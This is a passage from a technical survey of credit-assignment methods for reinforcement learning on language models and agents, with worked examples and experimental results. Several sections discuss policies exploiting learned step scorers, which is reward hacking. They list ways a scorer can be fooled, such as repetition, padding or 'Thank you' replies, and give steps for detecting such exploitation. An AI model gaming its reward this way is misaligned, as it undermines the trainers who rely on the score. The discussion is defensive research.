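| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
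| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The assessments helped in every case. Writing them before acting produced two thirds of the average gain, and using them as rewards added the other third, about 4 points. GRPO turns the summed reward into one weight for the whole attempt, so even these rewards don't assign credit to individual steps. They probably help by distinguishing between attempts with the same final result, so a group of failed attempts can still provide a training signal.

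The reward can also be exploited. In attempts of more than five turns, a failure with only positive assessments earns more than a success with only negative ones. The short period at full strength may have kept this from causing trouble.

### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

Before these methods, step rewards had improved training results only slightly. Setlur and colleagues put the gain in DeepSeekMath at 1 to 2% and describe the gains in Uesato and colleagues' work as quite small. The DeepSeek-R1 report (2025) then listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It explained that general reasoning does not divide clearly into steps, that reliable labels are hard to obtain at scale from either models or people, and that policies inevitably exploit a learned scorer, which then takes substantial resources to retrain. It found the scorers useful for ranking answers but not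 worth their overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Implicit rewards answer much of this. They apply to single tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and they need only the verdicts that the checker already provides. PRIME's continual retraining uses the same verdicts, though it still takes computation. PURE's results support DeepSeek's concern about exploitation as much as they answer it, since the minimum rule delayed the failure and only verified answers prevented it. Another option is to compute rewards from sampled results, which *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes as less open to exploitation than learned scores. Rewording a step can raise a learned score without improving the attempt, but it raises the measured success rate only if it helps.

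The largest gap in the replies is that their experiments were small. The policies had at most 9 billion parameters, and PURE's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek's judgement concerned a far larger model and much longer training, which gives a policy more time to learn to exploit a scorer's weaknesses.

### Adding step rewards and detecting exploitation

Step rewards are most promising when final verdicts are scarce or nearly every attempt fails. When groups of attempts regularly contain both successes and failures, outcome-only training is the baseline that step rewards have to beat. If outcome-only training leaves too many problems unsolved, a trainer can proceed as follows.

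1. Decide whether the score should mean correctness, chance of success or change, and test it on fresh attempts from the current policy. For the chance of success or the change, compare it with sampled continuations.
2. Try to fool the scorer before the policy does. Repeat the question, duplicate a step, reword a step at twice the length, cut the answer off early and submit "Thank you." None of these should raise the total reward.
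3. Start with potential-based shaping at $\gamma = 1$, with the final potential set to 0 and a separate weight for each step. This is as safe as a value baseline. If it brings no improvement, the scorer may still help as a source of bias towards promising steps, but from here on the policy can exploit it.
4. When adding such a bias, reward each step's change and limit its size. If step rewards lie between $-c$ and $+c$ and the code sums them over at most $n$ steps, keep $c$ below $1/(2n)$, so that no failure can outrank a success. For 50 steps that means less than 0.01 per step.
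5. Include verified answers for at least a tenth of the training problems, which was enough in PURE's main runs. Keep another set of verified problems out of training altogether.
6. At every training step, record the total step score, verified accuracy, the number and length of steps, repetition, and the share of answers that hit the token limit. PURE's last collapse took about five updates, so a check every 50 would have missed its start.
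7. Treat a rising step score with falling verified accuracy as exploitation. Stop, read the highest-scoring failures, return to a checkpoint from before the two diverged, and retrain the scorer with those failures as negative examples.
8. Fade the step rewards out and finish training on verified outcomes alone. Then compare the result with an outcome-only run that had the same total computation, including the cost of labelling and training the scorer.

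## Assigning credit after the outcome is known

A process reward model scores a step without access to the attempt's outcome. But the algorithm updates the policy only after the attempt ends, when it also has the result, the rest of the text and sometimes a message explaining what went wrong. Some methods use this information to divide the final reward among the steps. Others compare each action's probability with and without conditioning on the outcome.

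An explanation written after the result is known can be convincing but wrong. It therefore matters whether a method measures a step's effect on the outcome or only finds a plausible explanation, and whether errors in that explanation can change which policy training favours.

### Rewards from changes in prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turn credit assignment into a prediction problem. They train an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory, to predict the final return after every step of a finished episode. The change in the prediction at each step becomes that step's new reward, and the original reward at the end disappears. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the first step earns $g_0$, each later step earns $g_t - g_{t-1}$, and a correction at the end makes up for any remaining error:

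$$g_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(g_t - g_{t-1}) + (R - g_{T-1}) = R$$

With exact predictions, the three steps of the failed coat attempt receive 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to the actual reward of 0. The 0.8 is the first step's true credit of 0.3 plus the starting value of 0.5. The same 0.5 is added for every possible first step, so it acts as a baseline.

If the new rewards in every episode add up to the original return, every policy has the same expected return as before, however inaccurate the predictions are. The best policy therefore stays the same.

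This guarantee doesn't cover the shortcut that makes RUDDER fast. RUDDER can judge an action by averaging its immediate new reward and ignoring all later ones. This works if the later rewards average to zero whatever the learner does now. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that they do so exactly when the expected new reward equals the difference between successive action values. If the network predicts 0.1 after the good first step and 0.2 after a poor one, the totals are still right, but the shortcut ranks the poor step higher. Some RUDDER variants estimate the ignored future reward and add it back.

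For text, where the state is everything written so far, the new rewards are the same as potential-based shaping with the prediction as the potential, apart from the starting constant. So the shortcut is the same as using a value model at λ = 0. RUDDER's contribution is mainly the LSTM. A network that predicts afresh from each state makes different errors at successive steps, and each change in the error looks like a reward. An LSTM tends to change its prediction only when it stores something new, so more of its errors cancel between steps.

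Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of older methods. In one, the best two opening moves give a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of a 20-move episode, while any other opening gives 50 immediately. In another, an agent has to approach a bomb and defuse it, but every move towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and the positive reward comes only at the end. RUDDER learned faster than all the alternatives in each task, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

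The results on 52 Atari video games were less decisive. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores on 29 games and lower scores on 23. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable about a quarter of the time. The improvement was considerable on four games, including Bowling, that the paper selected for their delayed rewards. RUDDER also requires training a second network, which, according to the paper, has trouble with very long sequences. On Atari, this network processed only 500 frames at a time.

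When predictions on text are exact, the change in prediction after a step is that step's causal effect on the chance of success. A learned prediction depends on what the network associates with success, so if right answers often contain confident wording, the network may give credit to that wording even if it doesn't make success more likely.

### Shapley values

*SCAR* (2025) divides a reward using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value of a part is the average amount it adds to the total, over all possible orders of adding the parts. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) describes how SCAR divides a reward model's score for a finished reply among the reply's tokens or phrases. Earlier methods scored the beginnings of replies, which look unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

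Suppose a correct solution to the coat problem has two lines, and a scorer gives these invented scores to versions with lines missing.

| Lines present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "20% off 150 leaves 120" | 0.8 |
| "10% off 120 leaves 108" | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 |

In the written order, the first line adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.2. In the reverse order, the second line adds 0.45 and the first adds 0.05. The averages are 0.175 for the first line and 0.325 for the second, which sum to the whole increase of 0.5. The second line gets more credit because it repeats the 120 calculated in the first line.

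The reverse order never occurs in practice, since the model needs the first line to write the second. A Shapley value therefore measures how the score changes when text is missing, not how the policy would have continued after writing something else at that point. Using Shapley values doesn't by itself avoid scoring incomplete replies, because the definition requires a score with each combination of parts missing. An exact calculation for 20 phrases takes over a million scores, so longer replies need an approximation.

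Using Shapley values as step rewards can bias training, even though the shares add up to the reply's score minus a constant. A learner normally counts only the rewards from the current step onwards, which assumes that the current action can't change earlier rewards, but with Shapley values it can. If the second line were instead "10% off that leaves 108", it would score only 0.7 alone because "that" would refer to nothing. The full solution would still score 1, but the second line's share would fall from 0.325 to 0.2 and the first line's would rise from 0.175 to 0.3. Training would therefore favour the original wording, although both are equally good. Counting all the shares at every step would remove this bias, but would also give every step the same credit again.

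Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered methods that use later parts of a sequence to judge earlier ones, but they preferred differences between predictions, partly because these depend only on what has happened so far.

### Dividing credit within a reasoning trace

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to reasoning models and uses the policy itself as the predictor. The method splits a finished solution at markers such as line breaks, then merges the neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain. After each segment, it computes the probability the model assigns to the reference answer if thinking stops there, and the probability it assigns to the reference solution as a continuation. The change in the sum of these two probabilities determines the segment's share of the credit.

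The model only has to read the reference texts, which takes much less compute than generating continuations. Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured values from continuations for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments per solution, which took 100 GPU-hours. The estimates from the reference texts correlated fairly well with these measured values, especially late in a solution. Training with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as training without it.

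The shares multiply the weight for the whole attempt. Ielanskyi and colleagues require the shares to sum to 1 so that the total reward stays the same, but in their main run they divided by the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm). The table shows what each normalization would do to the failed coat attempt, using the true changes in value and GRPO's centred weight of −0.5.

| Step | Change in value | Divided by the sum, times −0.5 | Divided by the sum of absolute values, times −0.5 |
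|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20% off 150 leaves 120 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.14 |
| 2. A further 10% is 15 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.27 |
| 3. 120 − 15 = 105 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.09 |

Dividing by the plain sum recovers the true credit exactly, but it becomes unstable when the sum is near 0. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would reinforce the mistake. A reward that is never negative, such as the probability of the reference answer, keeps the signs right, but the shares still don't sum to 1 when some are negative. Even shares that sum to 1 don't guarantee the same best policy here, because each segment receives only its own share, as in RUDDER's shortcut.

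A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained for 500 steps with answers of up to 25,000 tokens. RREDCoT scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, against 85.0% for GRPO, and 47.5% against 44.2% on AIME 2026. It was 1.7 points behind on AIME 2025 and about 2 points ahead on each of two other tests. The AIME sets are so small that the largest lead amounts to fewer than two problems, and GRPO did not get the extra compute that RREDCoT used.

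The estimate also depends on the reference solution. A model could solve the coat problem by combining the two discounts into one of 28%. If the reference applies them one after the other, this correct step may make the reference solution less probable and so lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be meaningless for problems with several very different solutions, but assume such problems are rare in mathematics.

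### The hindsight ratio

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how much more or less probable an action becomes once the outcome is known. Let $h(a \mid s, z)$ be the probability that the policy took action $a$ in state $s$, given that outcome $z$ followed. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)}$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $z$ is success, the numerator on the right is the action value and the denominator is the state's value. It follows that

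$$A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s)\left(\frac{h(a \mid s, z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

If the two possible first steps in the coat problem, worth 0.8 and 0.2, are equally likely, the better one begins 80% of successful attempts and 50% of all attempts, a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Subtracting 1 from this ratio and multiplying by the average success rate of 0.5 gives an advantage of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the direct calculation, 0.8 − 0.5. An action that makes no difference is equally common among successful attempts and all attempts, so its ratio is 1 and it gets no credit.

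One successful attempt can therefore provide credit for both possible first steps, including the one the model didn't take. In the earlier one-parameter version of this choice, this kind of update has the correct mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.040 for the correct baseline. The reduction in variance is much greater in an episode with thousands of irrelevant choices, because their ratios are exactly 1, which removes them from the update.

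The difficulty is learning $h$. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a network is given a state and an outcome and predicts which action the policy took, but leaves open how to learn these probabilities from limited data. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the network has few successes to learn from. An error in $h$ also shifts the average update, whereas an error in a baseline at λ = 1 only adds noise.

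This credit is causal if the ratios are exact and the state includes everything the policy responds to. The policy samples its actions with known probabilities, so the choice of action within a given state is randomized, as in an experiment. Like any advantage, though, the credit describes only the current policy.

### Outcomes that reveal the action

Harutyunyan and colleagues also allow the outcome to be a later state instead of a final return. This fails if the later state records what the learner did. A finished text contains all its own tokens, so anyone who reads it knows every action with certainty. Then $h$ is 1 for the token that the model wrote and 0 for every alternative, and the update for a final reward $R$ becomes

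$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{h(a \mid s,z)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\,R = R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is the REINFORCE update. Hindsight has added nothing, because knowing the text identifies the action without showing whether it mattered.

The counterfactual approach is to ask whether a different action would have led to the same reward. To do this, $z$ must omit any detail that doesn't affect the reward, so two solutions that reach 108 euros by different routes count as the same outcome. If $z$ contains only the verdict, the ratio again measures relevance, but the learner needs many attempts to estimate it.

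A related counterfactual keeps luck fixed. If a network failure ruined an agent's attempt but was unrelated to the agent's command, a baseline may account for the failure by comparing the command with what other commands would have achieved on the same bad connection. If the command overloaded the network, accounting for the failure this way would remove credit that belongs to the command.

### Asking the policy to judge its own actions

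Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid training a network for $h$. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful final state into the prompt and has the policy compute the probability of each action it took. The score $q_t$ is roughly the average probability per token of the action at turn $t$. HCAPO divides it by the mean score over the whole attempt:

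$$\rho_t = \frac{q_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k q_k}$$

HCAPO limits how large or small this ratio can be, multiplies it by the discounted final reward and standardizes the result within the group. It adds the resulting correction to GRPO's weight. In successful attempts, it sets negative corrections to zero.

The denominator of HCAPO's ratio is the average over other actions in other states, but Bayes' rule requires the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. Suppose opening a drawer has a score of 0.9 with or without the outcome in the prompt, while the score for choosing the right drawer rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the outcome is included. The true ratios are 1 and 2, so only the choice of drawer deserves extra credit. HCAPO's ratios are 1.38 and 0.62, so it gives more credit to the routine action of opening a drawer.

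Tan and colleagues say they need the substitute because the space of possible actions is too large. But the ratio for the action taken requires only that action's probability, which the policy update already computes.

With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. Spreading credit over neighbouring actions raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. These large gains can't confirm the causal interpretation, because the score measures how predictable an action is in hindsight. The ratio also can't distinguish between actions in an attempt that earned 0, because it multiplies the reward.

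The method adds little computation, which *GraphHCA* (2026) describes as one additional pass of the policy. Based on operation counts from Shan and colleagues, rereading each attempt once adds about 20% to GRPO's computation, though using a separate prompt for every turn would add more. The method isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, since a policy can raise its credit by choosing actions that are easier to predict.

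### Learning from advice

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the outcome in the prompt with advice. In its method, RICL, a second language model reads what happened after a given state and writes feedback on what to do there. The policy then computes the probability of each action with and without the feedback. If $\pi'$ is the policy with feedback and $\pi_0$ the policy without it, the estimated advantage is, up to a constant for the state,

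$$\hat A(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Advice and outcomes work in opposite directions after a failure. Knowing that an attempt failed makes a mistake more probable in hindsight, while advice to avoid the mistake makes it less probable.

The paper proves that, for any two policies, some reward function exists under which this logarithm is proportional to an advantage. The theorem holds even when the advice is nonsense, so it doesn't show that this reward function is the one the task uses. Evidence for that has to come from experiments. In one, an agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. RICL estimated the advantages from about ten attempts as accurately as plain averaging did from about 1,000. However, the language model's training already covered what keys are for, and it would help less on an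 unfamiliar task.

The training method, RICOL, repeatedly moves the policy towards $\pi'$ while keeping it near the policy that collected the data. The experiments used four tasks from BabyAI, a simulated grid world where the agent follows instructions such as to pick up a particular object. The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini wrote the advice.

RICOL reached success rates similar to PPO's with about a tenth of the environment steps PPO needed to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about a fiftieth of the steps it needed to train a small network from scratch. RICOL's policy also outperformed its adviser, GPT-4o mini, when that model acted as the agent, so the policy learned more than its adviser's behaviour.

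Environment step counts leave out the advice, which takes a call to another model for each state visited. RICOL also finished with a second stage of training on the actual rewards, so its final success rates don't come from the advice alone. That stage is a useful safeguard, because the first stage follows the advice whether or not it is good.

In a separate test with handwritten feedback, the method still learned well when 30% of the feedback was wrong. Those errors were random, so they could partly cancel out. Consistent errors about the same situation would be harder to overcome. The current version also requires a list of all possible actions, which suits a grid world better than free text.

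### A teacher that has read the feedback

SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), applies the same comparison to every token. The policy writes an attempt $y$ to a prompt $x$. A copy of the policy then reads the attempt with extra information $f$ in its prompt, such as an error message or a verified solution. This copy is the teacher. As *DemoPSD* (2026) states the objective, training minimizes

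$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The gradient changes only the first distribution, so the teacher doesn't drift towards the student.

Differentiating the objective shows that each possible next token has a weight of $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{student}})$. Suppose that in the coat problem the student assigns a probability of 20% to a second discount of 15 euros and 80% to one of 12 euros. The teacher, which has been given the information that the second discount applies to the reduced price, assigns them 2% and 98%. The wrong number, 15, then has a weight of −2.3, and the right one, 12, has a weight of +0.2. These weights show where a single failed attempt went wrong and which token would have been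 better, while a reward of 0 shows only that the attempt failed.

SDPO needs no reward model or second attempt, but it does need a source of feedback. *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses SDPO as a baseline, gets the feedback from GPT-4o, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and uses a slowly updated average of the student as the teacher. The extra computation is roughly one more pass over the attempt, plus whatever is needed to produce the feedback.

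This objective does change the goal, because it contains no final reward and is lowest when the student writes as if it had already read the feedback. That is desirable for advice such as "check which price the percentage refers to", but riskier when the extra information includes the answer. A teacher given the answer 108 may assign a high probability to writing 108 without any working, and a student that learns to imitate this can only guess on a new problem.

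Venkatraman and colleagues also gave their value models the answer, but at λ = 1 those models affected only the noise in the update. In SDPO, the same information determines which tokens become more probable. The quality of the credit depends on how well the teacher interprets the feedback, and the objective does not measure whether changing a token would have changed the result.

### Tracing the verdict through its checks

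A program that scores an agent's work often tests several facts before it returns one number. In WebShop, it may check the product, its colour, its size and its price. VICT, from Li and colleagues, uses these checks to decide which actions deserve credit. It records which action changed, revealed or committed to the fact behind each check. It then edits the check results and recomputes the verdict to find a small set of checks that accounts for success or failure.

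Suppose an agent finds the right shoes within budget, selects the wrong size and buys them. GRPO penalizes all these actions equally. In VICT, changing the size check from failed to passed would repair the verdict, so the extra penalty goes to the actions linked to the size. The final weight at turn $t$ is

$$A_t = A^{\text{base}} + \lambda_V\,\mathrm{clip}(C_t, -c, c)$$

where $A^{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary group weight, $C_t$ is the correction from the checks, $\lambda_V$ sets its strength and $c$ limits its size. Where the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, VICT makes no correction.

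Li and colleagues compared several ways of using the same checks with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives mean success rates in percent over three runs.

| Credit rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for the whole attempt (GRPO) | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| VICT with shuffled links between actions and checks | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Credit for the action nearest in time to each check | 88.0 | 77.1 |
| Reward for each check | 88.6 | 78.2 |
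| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

Shuffling the links between actions and checks removes almost all the benefit, so matching them correctly matters. This is stronger evidence than HCAPO's gains provide, because the shuffled version also has corrections and differs only in where they go. A plain reward for each check gives about two thirds of the improvement over GRPO, so much of that improvement comes simply from having separate checks.

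VICT added 12 to 17% to training time on these two tasks. Most of the extra work is writing the code that exposes the checks, which took 6.5 to 11.5 hours for each environment. This code must also closely reproduce the original verdict, including on deliberately altered attempts, before VICT uses it. A learned judge that returns only a single verdict has no comparable checks to expose.

Li and colleagues note that a link makes an action eligible for credit but does not prove that the action caused the result. If the agent reads the shoe size on two different pages, both actions can receive credit although either would have been enough. Recomputing the verdict shows what the program would return if a check had passed, but not what the agent would have done next. They also do not guarantee that the correction preserves the best policy, though its limited size keeps the original outcome influential.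 When a task already has a program with separate checks, VICT is the most promising of these methods to try first. It is best to start with a plain reward for each check, to see whether the tracing is worth the extra work.

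## Testing whether the credit is right

Training VICT with shuffled links showed that its gains depended on matching actions to the right checks. Most papers report only that a new credit rule raised the final success rate, which is weaker evidence because the rate can rise even if the rule credits the wrong steps.

### Other explanations for a higher score

Methods that sample continuations, train a scorer or use feedback from another model give the learner extra computation or information, and either can raise the score even if the credit is no more accurate. Tuning the new method more carefully than the baseline can have the same effect.

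A change to the training goal is easier to overlook. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which a program checks a shop's database at the end. When they replaced the right-or-wrong verdict with a score for partial progress, the result on held-out tasks rose from 0.484 to 0.563, although every turn of an attempt still received the same credit. If an experiment changed both the reward and how it was divided among turns, researchers might attribute a gain like this to better credit assignment.

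Differences in set-up can be just as large. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, GACA, with results from other papers, including GiGPO scores of 86.7% and 93.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The higher GiGPO score comes from an updated training framework and a four-turn history window. GACA's 96.9% is only 3.6 points above that score, and it comes from one training run, at the checkpoint with the best validation score out of about 60.

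Researchers can make a stronger case for a credit rule by comparing its credits with the measured effects of actions, training with equal total compute, and shuffling the credits.

### Measuring the effect of an action

1. Pick random points in fresh attempts by the current policy, and record the method's credit for the action at each point.
2. Restore the state just before the action. For plain text, this is the text so far. For an agent, it also includes files, running programs and stored memory.
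3. Run the original action again, then return to the same state and run alternatives sampled from the policy.
4. Let the same policy finish each branch many times, under the same token limit and checker.
5. Subtract the average result of the alternatives from that of the original action, and compare the difference with the credit.

Rerunning the original action is necessary because its first result was partly luck. The mistake in the coat problem led to a failure, but the model recovers from it one time in five. The correct second step succeeds 95% of the time, so the measured difference is 0.2 − 0.95 = −0.75. The mistake's advantage is −0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6, because advantage compares the mistake with the policy's average action, and the policy makes this mistake 20% of the time and takes the correct step the other 80%.

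Chenchen Zhang's survey sets out when such a comparison is unbiased. Let $a$ be the original action and $a'$ an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q$. Let $\rho$ stand for everything that governs the rest of the attempt: the continuing policy, the length limit, the checker and the randomness. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the action}\big]$$

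The average measured difference is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both branches start from the same state (including its hidden parts), both actions are possible there, and $\rho$ is the same for both branches. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise without biasing the estimate.

The result applies only to the stated $q$ and $\rho$. The procedure samples the continuations from the current policy because a stronger model, such as a strong prover, could correct the 10% mistake and hide its effect.

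Some valid credit rules would fail a simple comparison within one attempt. With λ = 1 and an exact value model, the good first step gets −0.5 in the failed attempt, though its true credit is +0.3. A better test for such rules averages the credit over many continuations of each action, then compares two actions from the same state. The baseline is the same for both actions, so it cancels.

It also makes sense to test the measuring code on an artificial task whose effects are known, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does for its method of resampling steps.

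### When a record cannot settle the sign

Without restored states, a trainer has to rely on records of finished attempts. Zhang gives an example in which the text, action and reward are not enough to tell even whether an action helps or hurts.

Suppose an agent can fetch a file from a cache or a server. A hidden condition is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent uses the cache when the condition is 0 and the server when it is 1, and it always succeeds. The text before the choice is always the same. Two different environments would produce this record.

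| Hidden condition | Agent's choice | Recorded reward | Reward for the other choice in world A | Reward for the other choice in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cache | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Server | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the server always works and the cache works half the time, so the server's effect relative to the cache is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. In world B, the cache always works and the server works half the time, so the effect is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. Every record shows a success, so more records of the same kind won't help tell the two worlds apart, but restoring each hidden condition and trying both choices would distinguish them.

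The example applies to fewer cases than Zhang's discussion suggests, because the hidden condition must influence the agent's choice without appearing in the record. A language model samples its action from probabilities that depend on its input, so this can't happen if the record contains the complete input. Among attempts with identical input, the hidden condition would then be unrelated to the choice, and comparing average rewards would give the right sign. The problem arises when the record omits part of the input, such as stored memory or an image, or mixes attempts by different agents. With complete records, the main difficulty is that long inputs rarely recur.

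### How reliable the measurements are

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) applies the restored-state test to 172 turns from 43 ALFWorld attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each turn, the original action and four alternatives each received 16 continuations. Repeating this with new random seeds brought the total to 27,520 continuations.

The measured effects in the two sets had a linear correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of 0.33. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. This pattern would arise if a few turns mattered a great deal and the rest hardly at all. The large effects would dominate the linear correlation, while noise would determine the order of the others. Measurements like these are useful for finding the most important turns, but unreliable for ranking all of them.

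Noise also limits how closely even perfect credits can match the measurements. If two equally noisy sets of measurements have a linear correlation of $r$, perfect credits would correlate with either set at about $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.86 here. A trainer should repeat the measurements before attributing a low correlation to the credit rule.

In an earlier set with three continuations per action, Haiyue Zhang compared the actions' effects with credit from a rule adapted from HCAPO and with scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge. The median rank correlation within an attempt was 0.02 for the rule and 0.11 for the judge, and only the judge's was clearly above zero. With so few continuations, both figures probably understate the true agreement.

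Haiyue Zhang also tested whether credit helps to find the turn where a failed attempt went wrong. For each of 30 failures, Zhang returned to the turn with the lowest adapted HCAPO credit out of four candidates, chose the best of four alternative actions using one set of continuations, and measured its success on a second set. The success rate was 8.5 points higher than when repeating the original action. But the same procedure at a randomly chosen turn did only 3.3 points worse, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so much of the gain may come from trying several alternatives rather than from choosing the right turn.

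A test that picks the best of several alternatives needs a second set of continuations to measure the winner again. If four alternatives all succeed half the time and each is tried on 16 continuations, the one that scores highest will appear to succeed about 63% of the time on average. The second set removes this bias because it wasn't used to pick the winner.

### Feeding text back in

While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If a trainer feeds the text back in, the model recomputes these results, often adding numbers in a different order. Computers round after each operation, so the order can change the answer. With three significant figures, 1000 + 4 + 4 gives 1000 when added from left to right, but 1010 when the two fours are added first. These small differences can change which token the model samples next, and therefore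 the rest of the continuation.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the consequences at tokens where the model was undecided between two options. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, with four continuations for each option and the same random seeds every time. It had three passes:

1. Continue from the stored state and estimate the token's effect.
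2. Repeat the first pass exactly. The disagreement between these two passes is the noise floor.
3. Clear the stored state, feed the text back in and estimate the effect again.

Matteson counted how often the estimate changed between positive, zero and negative. It differed from the first pass in 15.1% of cases on an exact repeat and in 33.8% when the text was fed back in. This 18.7-point difference partly reflects which cases were counted, and falls to 11.7 points when only cases with a nonzero first-pass estimate are included. Complete reversals between positive and negative were much rarer, at 1.1% on the exact repeat and 3.9% when the text was fed back in.

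The percentages overstate how much these errors matter for training. The average change was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, so the errors largely spare methods that average over many tokens. Four continuations are also too few for a reliable comparison. If both options succeed half the time, two estimates with fresh random seeds would disagree about which option is better, or whether they tie, about 66% of the time, even with perfectly restored states.

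The errors matter more when a trainer selects individual tokens. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. Of all the tokens selected in either the first or third pass, 68% were selected in both. For the exact repeat, the share was 84%.

Matteson then used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how the system groups requests. With it, all three passes agreed at all 395 points tested. This is the cleanest remedy, though it slows generation somewhat. Without it, researchers can continue from the stored state where possible, and should in any case repeat some measurements and report how often they disagree. Matteson develops a tool for saving such states, but recommends the fixed-order software first. Matteson tested one inference engine and one kind of task, and did not repeat the third pass to measure its noise.

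### Training at equal total cost

Accurate credits are useful only if they improve training. A comparison with uniform credit should therefore give both methods the same total budget, with any computation that uniform credit saves used for more attempts. The budget should include continuations, calls to other models, labels, scorer training and failed tuning runs. Both methods should also get the same number of tuning trials. Reporting elapsed time alongside accuracy, as *VinePPO* does, also helps.

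The results of Zhou and colleagues illustrate why several seeds are necessary. With uniform credit and identical settings, five training runs scored between 0.504 and 0.608. Even the untrained model ranged from 0.496 to 0.597 between evaluations. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level requires about

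$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 3-point difference takes about seven runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 64. Evaluating one trained model several times doesn't replace these runs, because it leaves out the variation in training.

A test that takes less compute is to train every version for one update on the same batch of attempts, as Zhou and colleagues did. Using the same batch means differences in the data can't explain the result. But this doesn't test later training, when each policy would collect its own attempts.

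### Shuffling the credits

A shuffle keeps the credits but assigns them to steps at random. In the failed coat attempt, the three steps would receive +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2 in random order, so each would get about −0.17 on average, one third of the −0.5 total. If training works equally well after the shuffle, the benefit didn't come from giving the right credit to the right step.

The table shows three such tests. The last column gives the result of a simpler credit rule.

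| Credit rule and measure | Original | Shuffled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACA, ALFWorld success | 96.9% | 88.5% | 92.4% (constant mixture) |
| Credit for evidence found by each search, F1 | 54.34 | 52.22 | 51.25 (final outcome only) |
| Credit for visible progress, customer service | 0.510 | 0.513 | 0.563 (same credit for every turn) |

GACA mixes credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO's step credit, giving the step credit more weight at turns where the model's output was surprising. Shuffling these weights lowered success by 8.3 points, but this comparison alone would exaggerate GACA's benefit because shuffling does harm of its own. Compared with a constant weight with nearly the same average, GACA's weights gained about 4.5 points and the shuffled weights lost about 3.9.

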